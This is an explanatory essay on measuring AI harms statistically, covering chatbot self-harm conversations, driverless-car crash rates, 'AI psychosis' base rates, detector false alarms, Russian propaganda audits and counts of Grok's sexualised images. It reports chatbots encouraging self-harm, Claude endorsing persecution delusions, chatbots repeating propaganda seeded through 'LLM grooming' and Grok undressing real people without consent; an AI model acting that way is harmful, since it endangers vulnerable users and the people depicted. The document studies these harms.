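Even where data exist, the choice of unit can change the result. Santoro lists three candidates for AI in hospitals: each model output, each clinical decision that takes an output into account, and each patient encounter in which AI plays any part. Suppose AI contributes to 20 injuries in a hospital with 100,000 encounters, 400,000 assisted decisions and 30 million outputs. The rate is 1 injury per 5,000 encounters, 20,000 assisted decisions or 1.5 million outputs. If the hospital then switches on a background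 risk score that no doctor reads, the number of outputs rises and the rate per output falls, even though patients are no safer.

### A question, a tier and a trajectory

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to estimate harm and exposure separately from public sources. An analyst begins by writing a monitoring question that makes four choices explicit: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. For voice-cloning fraud, the question might be "Among British adults who receive a call in a cloned voice, how many lose money to the caller in a year?" If the analyst replaced "who receive a call in a cloned voice" with "who own a telephone", the victims would be the same but the rate would be far lower, and a large increase in calls would look as if each exposure had become more dangerous.

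The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two periods, using the best of four tiers of evidence:

1. An authoritative source, such as a regulator's crash records, gives the number directly.
2. Several partial sources, none of them complete, can be combined into an estimate.
3. Experts can give a plausible range where public data cannot.
4. The analyst abstains.

Abstention applies when the plausible values span more than a factor of 100, or when experts cannot agree. If a harm has somewhere between 1,000 and 200,000 victims a year, even a doubling would be too small to detect. Mengesha and colleagues treat abstention as a finding because it shows where data are missing. When one estimate deserves less confidence than the other, the overall conclusion gets the lower confidence.

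Comparing two periods can be more accurate than estimating the level in either one. If a database records 5% of cases in both years, its totals are far too low, but the ratio between them is correct. That ratio becomes unreliable if the share of cases recorded changes, which often happens with AI harms.

The last step combines the trend in exposure with the trend in harm per unit of exposure.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
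|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

An escalating harm calls for urgent action, while a concentrating one calls for targeted protection because fewer people are exposed but they fare worse. The label "mitigating" suggests that safeguards are working, though total harm may still be growing. The labels describe only the direction of change, so a receding harm may still be far larger than an escalating one.

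### Chatbots and self-harm

The main worked example concerns conversations in which Americans seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues ask in how many of these a chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025. No source gives the answer directly, so they build it from partial ones:

1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. They interpolate the months between.
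2. About 18% of these users are American, and ChatGPT's share of traffic to the main chatbots fell from roughly 75% to 60%. That implies 34 million American users of all chatbots per week at the start and 243 million at the end.
3. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They apply this share to every chatbot and every month.
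4. From OpenAI's tests, they estimate that ChatGPT's answers in such conversations were undesirable 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.55 |

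Exposure tripled and harm grew more slowly, so the classification is "mitigating". The count of harmful responses still rose by 1.6 million.

Mengesha and colleagues express their uncertainty by allowing each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then drawing many random combinations. Exposure rises and harm per conversation falls in about 82% of the draws, but the middle 95% of draws range from a fall of about 80% in harm per conversation to a rise of about 70%. The classifier then reduces the 82% to allow for how often the draws disagree about direction, which leaves 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating. The 58.6% is therefore a deliberately cautious score, not the probability that chatbots became safer.

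The error rates in step 4 are the weakest inputs. They come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which describes tests on conversations that the company selected because they were likely to produce bad answers. OpenAI warns that these error rates are "not representative of average production traffic", so 2.4 million and 4 million are not realistic estimates of how many conversations went wrong. The true numbers are probably much lower, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

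The trend could still be right if answers in easy and difficult conversations improved proportionally. OpenAI provides some support for this: it estimates that its updates cut unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real use. But OpenAI measured its own product against its own standard, and a reply can fall short of that standard without encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it.

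The size of the improvement also depends on who grades the answers. The ratios in step 4 imply that undesirable answers were 87% less common with the October version of GPT-5 than with the older GPT-4o. When clinicians graded 630 responses to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, they found a 52% reduction. Agreement between clinicians ranged from 71% to 77% across the mental health topics OpenAI tested. If we use the clinicians' figure instead of 87%, harm per conversation falls by only about 20–30% between 2024 and 2025, and the classifier puts most of its weight on "unclassifiable".

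Applying ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot is also a large assumption. By the end of 2025, other products had about 40% of the traffic. Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini, the second largest, by May 2026. Character.AI, where users talk to invented personas, grew from 28 million to 45 million monthly users and is popular with teenagers. Many of the best-known suicide cases involve teenagers, and critics say that such products are designed to agree with users. If the other chatbots did not improve, the overall fall in harm per conversation would be about 30% rather than 45%. The trend would reverse only if they had become considerably worse.

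Errors in the number of users matter less than they seem to. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harmful responses by multiplying conversations by an error rate, so if they overestimated conversations by half in both years, they also overestimated harm by half, and the ratio of harm to conversations doesn't change. Their simulation nevertheless treats harm and exposure as independent. The conclusion about harm per conversation depends almost entirely on the error rates and on whether they apply to other companies' products.

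The method also gives every conversation equal weight. A single poor answer to an adult counts as much as a months-long exchange with a fourteen-year-old that ends in suicide. The average could therefore fall while deaths rise, if the remaining failures occur in the most dangerous conversations.

### The self-driving test

Crash rates can be estimated for driverless cars because American regulators require companies to report crashes. Mengesha and colleagues found that reported crashes causing injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the cars' mileage grew from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. Their classifier gives "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

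The mileage for 2025 is an extrapolation from announcements by Waymo, the largest operator, and depends on Waymo's share of all driverless miles. Mengesha and colleagues averaged the results from two estimates of that share, 49% and 68%. Either estimate alone would give a 2025 rate of about 4.4 or 7.5 crashes per million miles, both below the 2024 rate. The trend is therefore much better supported than the one for chatbots, although some crashes may appear in the records more than once.

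Abraham and colleagues tested whether an analyst could have seen such trends without the official data. California requires companies that test driverless cars to report collisions within ten days. The researchers compared these reports with driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. They used the same rules to sort each month in both series into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated".

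The two series gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The kappa score, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.062. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.123), and allowing for late news reports did not help much. Several turning points in the official records, including one early in the pandemic, did not appear in the database.

This was a hard test for the database, which recorded at most four driverless-car incidents a month and none in more than half of the months. Its entries also covered places outside California and cars with human supervisors, such as Teslas, so better matching might have improved the agreement. But driverless cars receive heavy press coverage, and an analyst studying a less newsworthy harm would usually have even less data.

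Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts who know the industry should interpret the data. By reading individual reports, they identified Waymo's early testing in 2016, the expansion of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. The reports therefore contain useful detail, but the researchers already knew this history, so their reading does not show that a panel could identify such changes in an unfamiliar field.

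A rate can be uncertain even when it is based on official mileage. Incidents in the database stayed roughly level while incidents per million miles declined, but a decline of that size could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.274). The decline is consistent with safer cars but is not strong evidence for them.

### When there is no rate to report

Rates are especially difficult to estimate for deliberate harms because criminals do not report their failed attempts. The relevant exposure for a scam is the number of attempts, most of which leave no record. Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify deepfake investment scams in the United States and abstained. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, in the first year with a dedicated section on it. Older surveys suggest that fewer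 than 5% of fraud victims complain to any authority, so there could be twenty times as many victims as complaints.

They found exposure figures only from security companies, such as a 1,300% rise in deepfake fraud attempts against call centres. They thought it more likely than not that attempts were growing faster than losses, which would mean that attempts had become less successful. They answered "unclassifiable" because they could not measure the difference.

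Data on cyberattacks against large financial firms were contradictory. In Verizon's yearly survey of breaches, the number at financial organisations known to have at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Neither change establishes a trend, because Verizon's sources vary from year to year and it did not know the size of most of the organisations. An advocate for tighter rules and a bank's press office could still each cite the number that suited them.

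The same caution applies to wrongful arrests after a facial recognition error. Campaigners documented about two a year in the United States. Federal agencies made about 60,000 searches over several years, but state and local police make most searches, and nobody has a full count of theirs. A rate calculated from these figures would be unreliable, however reassuring it looked, because the arrest count is almost certainly too low and the search count covers the wrong agencies.

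### Background rates and "AI psychosis"

Some harms would be common among AI users even if AI had no effect. "AI psychosis" is a popular term for cases in which people develop or deepen delusions while talking to a chatbot. Several cases have been widely reported, but the reports alone don't establish whether the chatbot caused them. Estimating how many cases to expect by coincidence requires a base rate, the frequency of psychosis in the population with or without AI.

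*International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 177 studies and estimated 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, 800 million people, roughly the number who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025, would have about 213,000 new cases a year, or 4,100 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect. Some of those people would discuss their delusions with it as they fell ill. Journalists could therefore report a genuine new case every day without showing that chatbots had made psychosis more common.

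Uncertainty about the background rate can also hide a real effect. If chatbots raised the rate by a tenth, there would be about 21,000 additional cases a year, a serious public health problem. But the 95% confidence interval around the pooled rate runs from 22.0 to 31.7 per 100,000 people, or from 176,000 to 254,000 cases among 800 million people. The true uncertainty is even wider, because the studies covered adults aged 18 to 64, 79% were from Europe, and their results varied greatly between places and methods. A company therefore could not rule out thousands of extra cases by saying that the known cases were no more than expected.

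OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among 800 million users, that would be 560,000 people, more than 130 times the 4,100 new disorders expected in a week. But the two figures measure different things. Jongsma and colleagues counted only first episodes, while a user who has had schizophrenia for twenty years could appear in OpenAI's figure every week. OpenAI's figure also includes mania, which can occur without psychosis, and is based on possible signs in messages rather than diagnoses.

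Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 also wouldn't give a yearly one, because it would count many of the same people more than once. The rate depends on the denominator too. OpenAI reports that 0.01% of messages contain such signs, a seventh of the share of users. Both figures describe the same problem on the same service, so a writer can choose whichever one better alarms or reassures readers.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander surveyed readers of Astral Codex Ten to estimate how common AI psychosis is, and reported the results in *In Search Of AI Psychosis*. He did not reveal the topic beforehand, to avoid attracting people with a story to tell. The 4,156 respondents reported 77 cases among themselves, their families, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends. If each respondent had 150 such people in mind, that is 77 cases among 623,400 people, or about 1 in 8,000. Alexander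 rounded this to 1 in 10,000 and treated it as a yearly rate because chatbots had been popular for only about a year.

The survey included two questions with known answers to test whether people could report reliably on their acquaintances. Their reports implied that 0.3% of people have an identical twin (the true figure is about 0.4%) and that 1.2% of Americans are called Michael (about 1.3%). This is good evidence that respondents could count people they knew, but weaker evidence that they could count cases of psychosis, because a friend's delusions may be less obvious than a friend's name.

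Alexander could classify 66 of the descriptions. Six did not involve psychosis, and in 19 the person had already had a psychotic illness before using AI. Another 19 had other risk factors, such as drug use, and 16 had acquired strange ideas but otherwise remained mostly normal. Only six had become fully psychotic with no known risk factor. Alexander used these six for a strict estimate of 1 in 100,000 people a year. With so few cases, chance could easily have halved or doubled that rate. Alexander offers both estimates only as orders of magnitude.

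| Source | What it counts | Rate | Among 800 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jongsma and colleagues | New psychotic disorders from any cause | 26.6 per 100,000 a year | 213,000 a year |
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% in a week | 560,000 in a week |
| Astral Codex Ten, loose definition | People whose acquaintances noticed "AI psychosis" | 1 in 10,000 a year | 80,000 a year |
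| Astral Codex Ten, strict definition | Those who became fully psychotic with no known risk factor | 1 in 100,000 a year | 8,000 a year |

The survey's denominator includes acquaintances who never use chatbots, so the rate among users would be somewhat higher. Even the strict estimate may include cases that AI did not cause, since some people with no known risk factor become psychotic anyway. If AI caused all the cases in that estimate, they would add about 4% to the background rate, an increase unlikely to show up in ordinary psychiatric statistics.

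### False alarms at low prevalence

When a company searches millions of conversations for something rare, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 0.07% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector has a sensitivity of 99%, so it finds 99% of them, and a specificity of 99.5%, so it correctly clears 99.5% of everyone else. These are the results for a million users:

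| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs present | 693 | 7 | 700 |
| Signs absent | 4,997 | 994,303 | 999,300 |
| Total | 5,690 | 994,310 | 1,000,000 |

Only 693 of the 5,690 alerts are correct, or about 12%. The detector is rarely wrong about any one person, but there are so many unaffected people that false alerts outnumber correct ones by seven to one. A monitor that published the share of flagged users would report 0.57%, eight times the true figure.

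An analyst who knows the detector's error rates can correct for them, but small mistakes in those rates greatly change the result. If the real specificity were 99.4% and the analyst assumed 99.5%, the corrected estimate would be about 0.17% rather than 0.07%. Improvements to the detector can also create a false trend. Raising specificity from 99.5% to 99.6% would reduce the number of flagged users by 18% even if no one's mental health had changed.

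OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, warning that small differences in measurement can significantly change its numbers. Its post gives neither the sensitivity nor the specificity of its method. If 0.07% is the share of users the system flagged, its false alarm rate must be below 0.07%, far better than in this example. Otherwise OpenAI must have corrected the figure, for instance by checking a sample of the alerts. Readers need to know whether it was corrected, because a raw figure could consist largely of false alarms, while a well-corrected one could be close to the truth. OpenAI also says that later figures may not be comparable with these as its methods change, so a future rise or fall may not reflect a real trend.

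A detector can be useful even when prevalence is low. Trained staff who review the alerts need to look at 5,690 users rather than a million, and they miss only seven of those with real signs. But it is a mistake to publish alerts as though they were cases, as happened with Amazon's million reports of abuse material.

### Is harm per use falling?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt at an answer. Its lead author works for a company that insures AI. The report builds one index of incidents and another of usage, each starting at 1 in 2023. The incident index averages generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures on moderation and banned accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic. The usage index combines numbers of users, messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending, which counts double.

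By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen by about 80%. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio after leaving out one or two series at a time. It fell in 44 of 45 versions, so no single source accounts for the result.

This does not protect the result from biases that affect many of the series. Recorded incidents divided by usage still equals the harm rate multiplied by the share of harms that are reported. Trout and colleagues suspect that failures increasingly go unreported as AI becomes routine. If the reported share had dropped to a fifth of its earlier level, the ratio would have fallen by 80% without any improvement in safety. Their incident index also mixes completed harms with misuse that companies prevented, so better detection can raise the index.

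The choice of usage measure also matters. Measured against business spending on AI models, the technology looks more than ten times safer over the period, because spending rose 25-fold while incidents in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled. But more spending does not mean proportionately more opportunities for harm to the public. Trout and colleagues also compared OpenAI's moderation activity with ChatGPT's daily messages, and that ratio fell by only 12.5% between 2024 and 2025. They describe their overall finding as "directional but not definitive", though even "directional" may be too strong given how little is known about reporting.

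Data from Anthropic point the other way for one type of harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over personal judgements and decisions to the chatbot. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, and about 1 in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. In some of the worst conversations, Claude endorsed elaborate persecution stories with replies such as "CONFIRMED".

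These rates are useful because they have a denominator, but they mostly describe potential harm. The researchers could see a chatbot endorse a delusion, but usually not what the user did next. Readers also can't compare the rates directly with OpenAI's figures, because someone who has thirty conversations in a week appears thirty times in Anthropic's denominator and once in OpenAI's weekly count of users.

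Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in conversations on which users had submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm, or with conditions such as vulnerability that make harm more likely, rose over the year, especially after May. This is evidence against a general fall in harm per use, but it is not strong, because people who rate conversations are not typical users and the mix of raters may have changed. The rise coincided with new model releases, but the researchers do not attribute it to them and say that users may have come to trust AI more.

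Users also rated these conversations more positively than average, so the people most affected may be among the least likely to complain. A monitor that relied on complaints would miss much of this harm, and a company that relied on user satisfaction might count it as success. Repeating the analysis of 1.5 million conversations a year later, with the same tool and definitions, would indicate the trend better than the feedback data.

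## Audits and samples behind headline percentages

Outsiders can't read everything that people ask a chatbot or see every image it makes. Most headline percentages about AI therefore come from a sample, or from an audit in which researchers write their own test questions and grade the answers. Such a percentage describes the items that the researchers examined. To judge whether it describes anything else, a reader needs to know:

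1. how the researchers chose the items
2. who or what classified them, and by what rule
3. what population the items stand for.

When researchers draw items at random from a known total, they can calculate how far chance is likely to have shifted the result. A larger sample reduces this sampling error, but it does not reduce classification error, which occurs when a person or a program puts an item in the wrong category. A program that mistakes sportswear for underwear will keep doing so however many items it checks. A larger sample also will not make the result representative if researchers picked the items because they expected to find problems.

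### Russian propaganda: 33% or 5%

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit that found chatbots repeated those claims 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran their own test that April and found a rate of 5% (2025, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*).

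In 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, on 15 of the network's false claims, according to heise online's *Poisoning training data*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes an earlier audit in which NewsGuard tested each claim with three prompts: a neutral one that asked for the facts, a leading one that assumed the claim was true and asked for more, and a malicious one meant to elicit disinformation. If the 2025 audit used the same design, it produced 15 × 3 × 10 = 450 responses, which fits the published results. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.5% of cases, debunked it in 48.2% and gave an inconclusive answer in 18.2%. Out of 450, that would be about 151, 217 and 82 responses.

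Alyukov and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions. They adapted five from NewsGuard's report, wrote three about well-known claims, such as that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and based five on obscure stories from Pravda sites. They asked each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, and coded the answers by hand. Of 416 responses, 21 supported the false claim, and 14 of those came from Gemini. Thirty-four responses (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of these used it to support the claim. Most of the others called the claim unverified or linked it to disinformation, while ten presented it as one of several conflicting reports.

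| | Sadeghi and Blachez (NewsGuard) | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| False claims | 15 | 13 |
| Wording | Neutral, leading and malicious, if as in 2024 | Neutral |
| Responses | Probably 450 | 416 |
| Responses that repeated the claim | 33% | 5% |

The wording probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard's prompt "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" presupposes that Ukraine's president banned Donald Trump's social network. Six chatbots confirmed the ban, according to The Daily Declaration's *Sobering Study Uncovers Russian Propaganda in AI Chatbots* (2025). Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and told the chatbot to begin with "yes" or "no", which makes the claim easier to reject.

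Both results could be right about the same chatbots. Suppose, with invented rates, that the chatbots repeat a false claim in response to 5% of neutral prompts, 30% of leading ones and 65% of malicious ones. The overall rate would be 33% in an audit with equal numbers of each and 5% in an audit with only neutral prompts. If 90% of real users' questions about these claims were neutral, 9% leading and 1% malicious, the chatbots would repeat a false claim in about 8% of their answers to those questions.

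Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its grading rules, and for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. They also accuse it of confusing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. That accusation looks doubtful, since NewsGuard's results list debunked claims separately. But without the grading rules, outsiders can't check how it sorted borderline answers.

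The later audit may have been too easy a test for the chatbots. NewsGuard had published its findings six weeks earlier, so by April a chatbot that searched the web could find articles debunking some of the claims. The audit collected 416 responses, but three of the four chatbots almost always gave the same verdict when asked again, so its result depends mainly on 13 questions. NewsGuard's result depends on 15 claims, out of at least 207 false ones it had traced to the network.

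### "LLM grooming" and data voids

Sadeghi and Blachez also concluded that the chatbots gave false answers because the network was deliberately infiltrating them, a tactic the American Sunlight Project had named "LLM grooming", after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, propagandists flood the web with false articles so that AI companies collect them as training data. A chatbot may also find the articles when it searches the web for an answer.

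NewsGuard had reasons to suspect this. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet *Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?* points out that it has a rather small audience, which is odd if its owners want to persuade people. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". Seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles as sources. It was also reasonable to include malicious prompts in the audit, because propagandists use chatbots too. But Dougan's speech is evidence only of what propagandists hope for, and the citations are evidence only that chatbots can find the articles. To establish that the articles made chatbots repeat more falsehoods, NewsGuard would have needed to compare the chatbots' answers with what they would have said without the articles.

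Alyukov and colleagues think data voids are a better explanation than grooming. A data void is a topic on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns mostly poor ones. Journalists have written a lot about whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, but very little about whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. If grooming had worked broadly, Pravda citations should have appeared in answers about both kinds of topic. They appeared in none of the 96 answers about well-known claims, in 14 of 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions and in 20 of 160 answers to the questions modelled on Pravda stories.

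This is reasonable evidence that data voids explain the citations, although three well-known claims make a small comparison group. It is weaker evidence about training data, because a model could repeat a falsehood from its training data without citing a source, and Gemini, which gave two-thirds of the false answers, never cited a Pravda site. Alyukov and colleagues also can't rule out that the chatbots made up some answers. Grooming and data voids may also work together, since a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids, intentionally or not. AI companies can respond to grooming by excluding known propaganda sites, but filling a void requires someone to publish reliable information.

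Neither audit measures how often ordinary users encounter Russian propaganda. That would take a random sample of real conversations, which only the companies have. NewsGuard's 33% is useful as a stress test because it suggests what happens when users assume a falsehood or want help spreading one. The 5% is a better guide for someone who has heard a rumour and asks whether it is true. But most people never ask a chatbot about any of these claims. If one conversation in 10,000 concerned such a claim, a 33% failure rate would affect about one conversation in 30,000. Alyukov and colleagues consider it unlikely that users will meet such content under normal conditions, which is plausible but can't be established with 13 questions that researchers chose.

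Both audits also tested chatbots that companies have since replaced, and results can differ between versions. In a small additional test by Alyukov and colleagues, Grok-3 supported false claims in 10% of its responses, while Grok-2 supported none in the same location.

Writers soon began citing the 33% without the conditions behind it. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* reported that chatbots repeated the network's arguments a third of the time, but did not describe the prompts. A year later *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a new language model, cited the figure as part of its case for extra filtering of Russian-language training data. Excluding known propaganda sites would make sense even if the rate were 5%, but an engineer who took 33% as the normal failure rate would misjudge how much the filter could achieve.

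### Counting Grok's images

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on Musk's social media platform X. In late December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users edit posted photographs with Grok in one click, and many users asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis. Because Grok posted the results publicly, outsiders could sample them and estimate the total.

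The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) covers the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. Its researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million. With the help of AI tools, they classed 12,995 as sexualised, 101 of which appeared to show children. They then scaled these counts up to estimate totals for all 4.6 million or so images.

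For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* items, the 95% confidence interval is roughly *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.65 and *n* = 20,000, the margin of error is 0.7 percentage points.

| | Images in sample | Share | Estimated total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images | 12,995 | 65% | 3.00 million | 2.97 to 3.03 million |
| Sexualised images of likely children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,000 | 19,000 to 28,000 |

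The sample's precision depends mainly on how many images the researchers drew, so it hardly matters that they drew less than half a percent of the total. The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on only 101 images.

These intervals don't account for images placed in the wrong category. The Center reports that its tool for detecting sexualised images had an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged images that really were sexualised, with recall, the share of sexualised images that the tool flagged. It equals 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false alarms + misses). If all the tool's errors were false alarms, the sample contained about 11,760 sexualised images, which gives a total of 2.7 million. If all of them were misses, it contained about 14,360, which gives 3.3 million. Classification error could therefore move the estimate by about 300,000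 in either direction, ten times as much as sampling error. This range holds only if the tool did as well on the sample as it had in testing.

### What counts as sexualised

The definition matters even more. The Center counted photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or situations, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. That would include both a man in swimming trunks and a woman whose clothes a user had replaced with a transparent bikini.

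In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) of the New York Times used a narrower category, sexualised images of women, and estimated that there were at least 1.8 million. They analysed 525,000 images that Grok had posted from 1 to 7 January. One AI model identified images containing women, another classified images as sexual or not, and the newspaper checked a selection by hand. They found that at least 41% were sexualised images of women and applied that share to the 4.4 million images that Grok had posted between 31 December and 8 January. The 4.4 million figure came from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, and is consistent with the Center's 4.6 million, which covers two more days.

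In *Grok Unleashed* (2026), Paul Bouchaud of the research group AI Forensics examined a slightly earlier period. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and used a Google model to look for people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions.

| Source | Period | What counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
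| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Anyone in a sexual situation or revealing clothing | 65% |

TechSpot reported a still higher share, 85%, from the researcher Genevieve Oh.

Much of the disagreement disappears when the comparison includes only women. In Bouchaud's data, 81% of the people in minimal attire were women, so images of such women made up about 43% of the total. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* attributes a figure of almost two million images of women to the Center. That figure is not in the Center's own table but, if correct, also amounts to about 43%. The definitions and dates differ, so some of this agreement with the newspaper's 41% may be luck, but it still makes a gross error in any one of the three less likely. The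 gap between "1.8 million" and "3 million" comes mostly from whether the count includes men, and hardly at all from sampling error.

The figure for children is much less certain. At a prevalence of 0.5%, most of an AI tool's alerts could easily be false, so the Center had people check whether the person in each flagged image was clearly under 18. This check removes false alarms but can't recover images that the software missed. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025) tested three detectors, and the best found only 75.3% of the images that showed children. If the Center's software did no better, the true total would be about 31,000, which is outside the 95% interval.

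Bouchaud's results suggest a number lower than 23,000. Among the 20,000 images, Bouchaud found 30 of girls or very young women in minimal attire, or 0.15%. At that rate, 4.6 million images would include about 7,000. The rate may have risen after 1 January, when Bouchaud's collection ended, and the two groups may have judged age differently. Either way, the 23,000 figure is better evidence that there were thousands of such images than of the exact number.

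### Consent

The Center did not examine the original photographs or users' prompts. It said it therefore could not tell which images Grok had made from a real photograph, whether the original was already sexualised, or whether the person shown had consented. The Independent reported these limits, and Engadget explained in *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* that the total could include people Grok had invented from a written description.

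Other reports added details that the Center had left open. An automatically written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), describes all 3 million images as non-consensual. heise online's *Analyses* calls them "deepfakes". Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) calls them "sexually explicit", although the Center's definition includes images of ordinary swimwear.

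Consent was probably missing in a great many cases. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of users who summoned Grok in a reply were replying to someone else's post, though most of these replies did not ask for an image. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) studied the requests themselves, using public conversations with Grok collected between 19 February and 27 March, after X had restricted the feature. In about 3% of the 50,041 image conversations they could analyse, a user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied. In 96% of these cases, the user referred to the person in the picture as someone else. Fontana and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a rough guide to consent, because users can have a friend's permission or pretend that a photograph shows themselves.

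X's restrictions probably reduced the share of harmful images, but the difference between 65% and 3% doesn't measure that reduction, because the Center would count an image of an invented woman in a bikini and Fontana and colleagues would not.

Their study also measured classification error directly. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, but a human annotator confirmed only 1,526. The model's count would have put the share at 5.3%. Sampling error, by comparison, is about 0.15 percentage points. Missing images could matter as much as the model's mistakes. The researchers could not retrieve the images from another 1,436 conversations, possibly because X or the users had removed them, and offensive images are especially likely to be removed. In the extreme case that all of these conversations qualified, the share would be 5.8%.

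Nobody has applied this method to the images from the peak in January, so the number of non-consensual images among the 3 million remains unknown. The Center is a campaign group that Musk sued in 2023 over its research on X, and it might have had reasons to prefer a broad definition. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. The Center's estimate is still informative because it published its definition, its counts and the total it had sampled from, so readers can redo the calculation on stricter assumptions. They can't do that with NewsGuard's 33%. If only one image in ten showed a real person who had not agreed to it, Grok would still have posted about 300,000 such images in 11 days. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to researchers cited by Conger and colleagues.

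## How exposure concentrates in a few people

A monitor that counts carefully and chooses a sensible denominator can still mislead people by publishing an average. The average describes most people when everyone has about the same exposure to a harm, but if a small group has nearly all the exposure, it is much too high for almost everyone else and much too low for the group.

Before the 2016 US presidential election, Russia ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. According to Budak and colleagues, 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to these accounts, and 10% accounted for 98%.

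| Users | Exposures | Exposures per person |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 7,000 | 700 |
| Next 90 | 2,800 | 31 |
| Other 900 | 200 | 0.2 |
| All 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |

The mean is 10 exposures, but hardly anyone is close to it. The bottom 900 people share only 200 exposures, so at least 700 of them see no Russian posts. If the top ten people closed their accounts, the mean would fall from 10 to 3 without any change in what the other 990 see.

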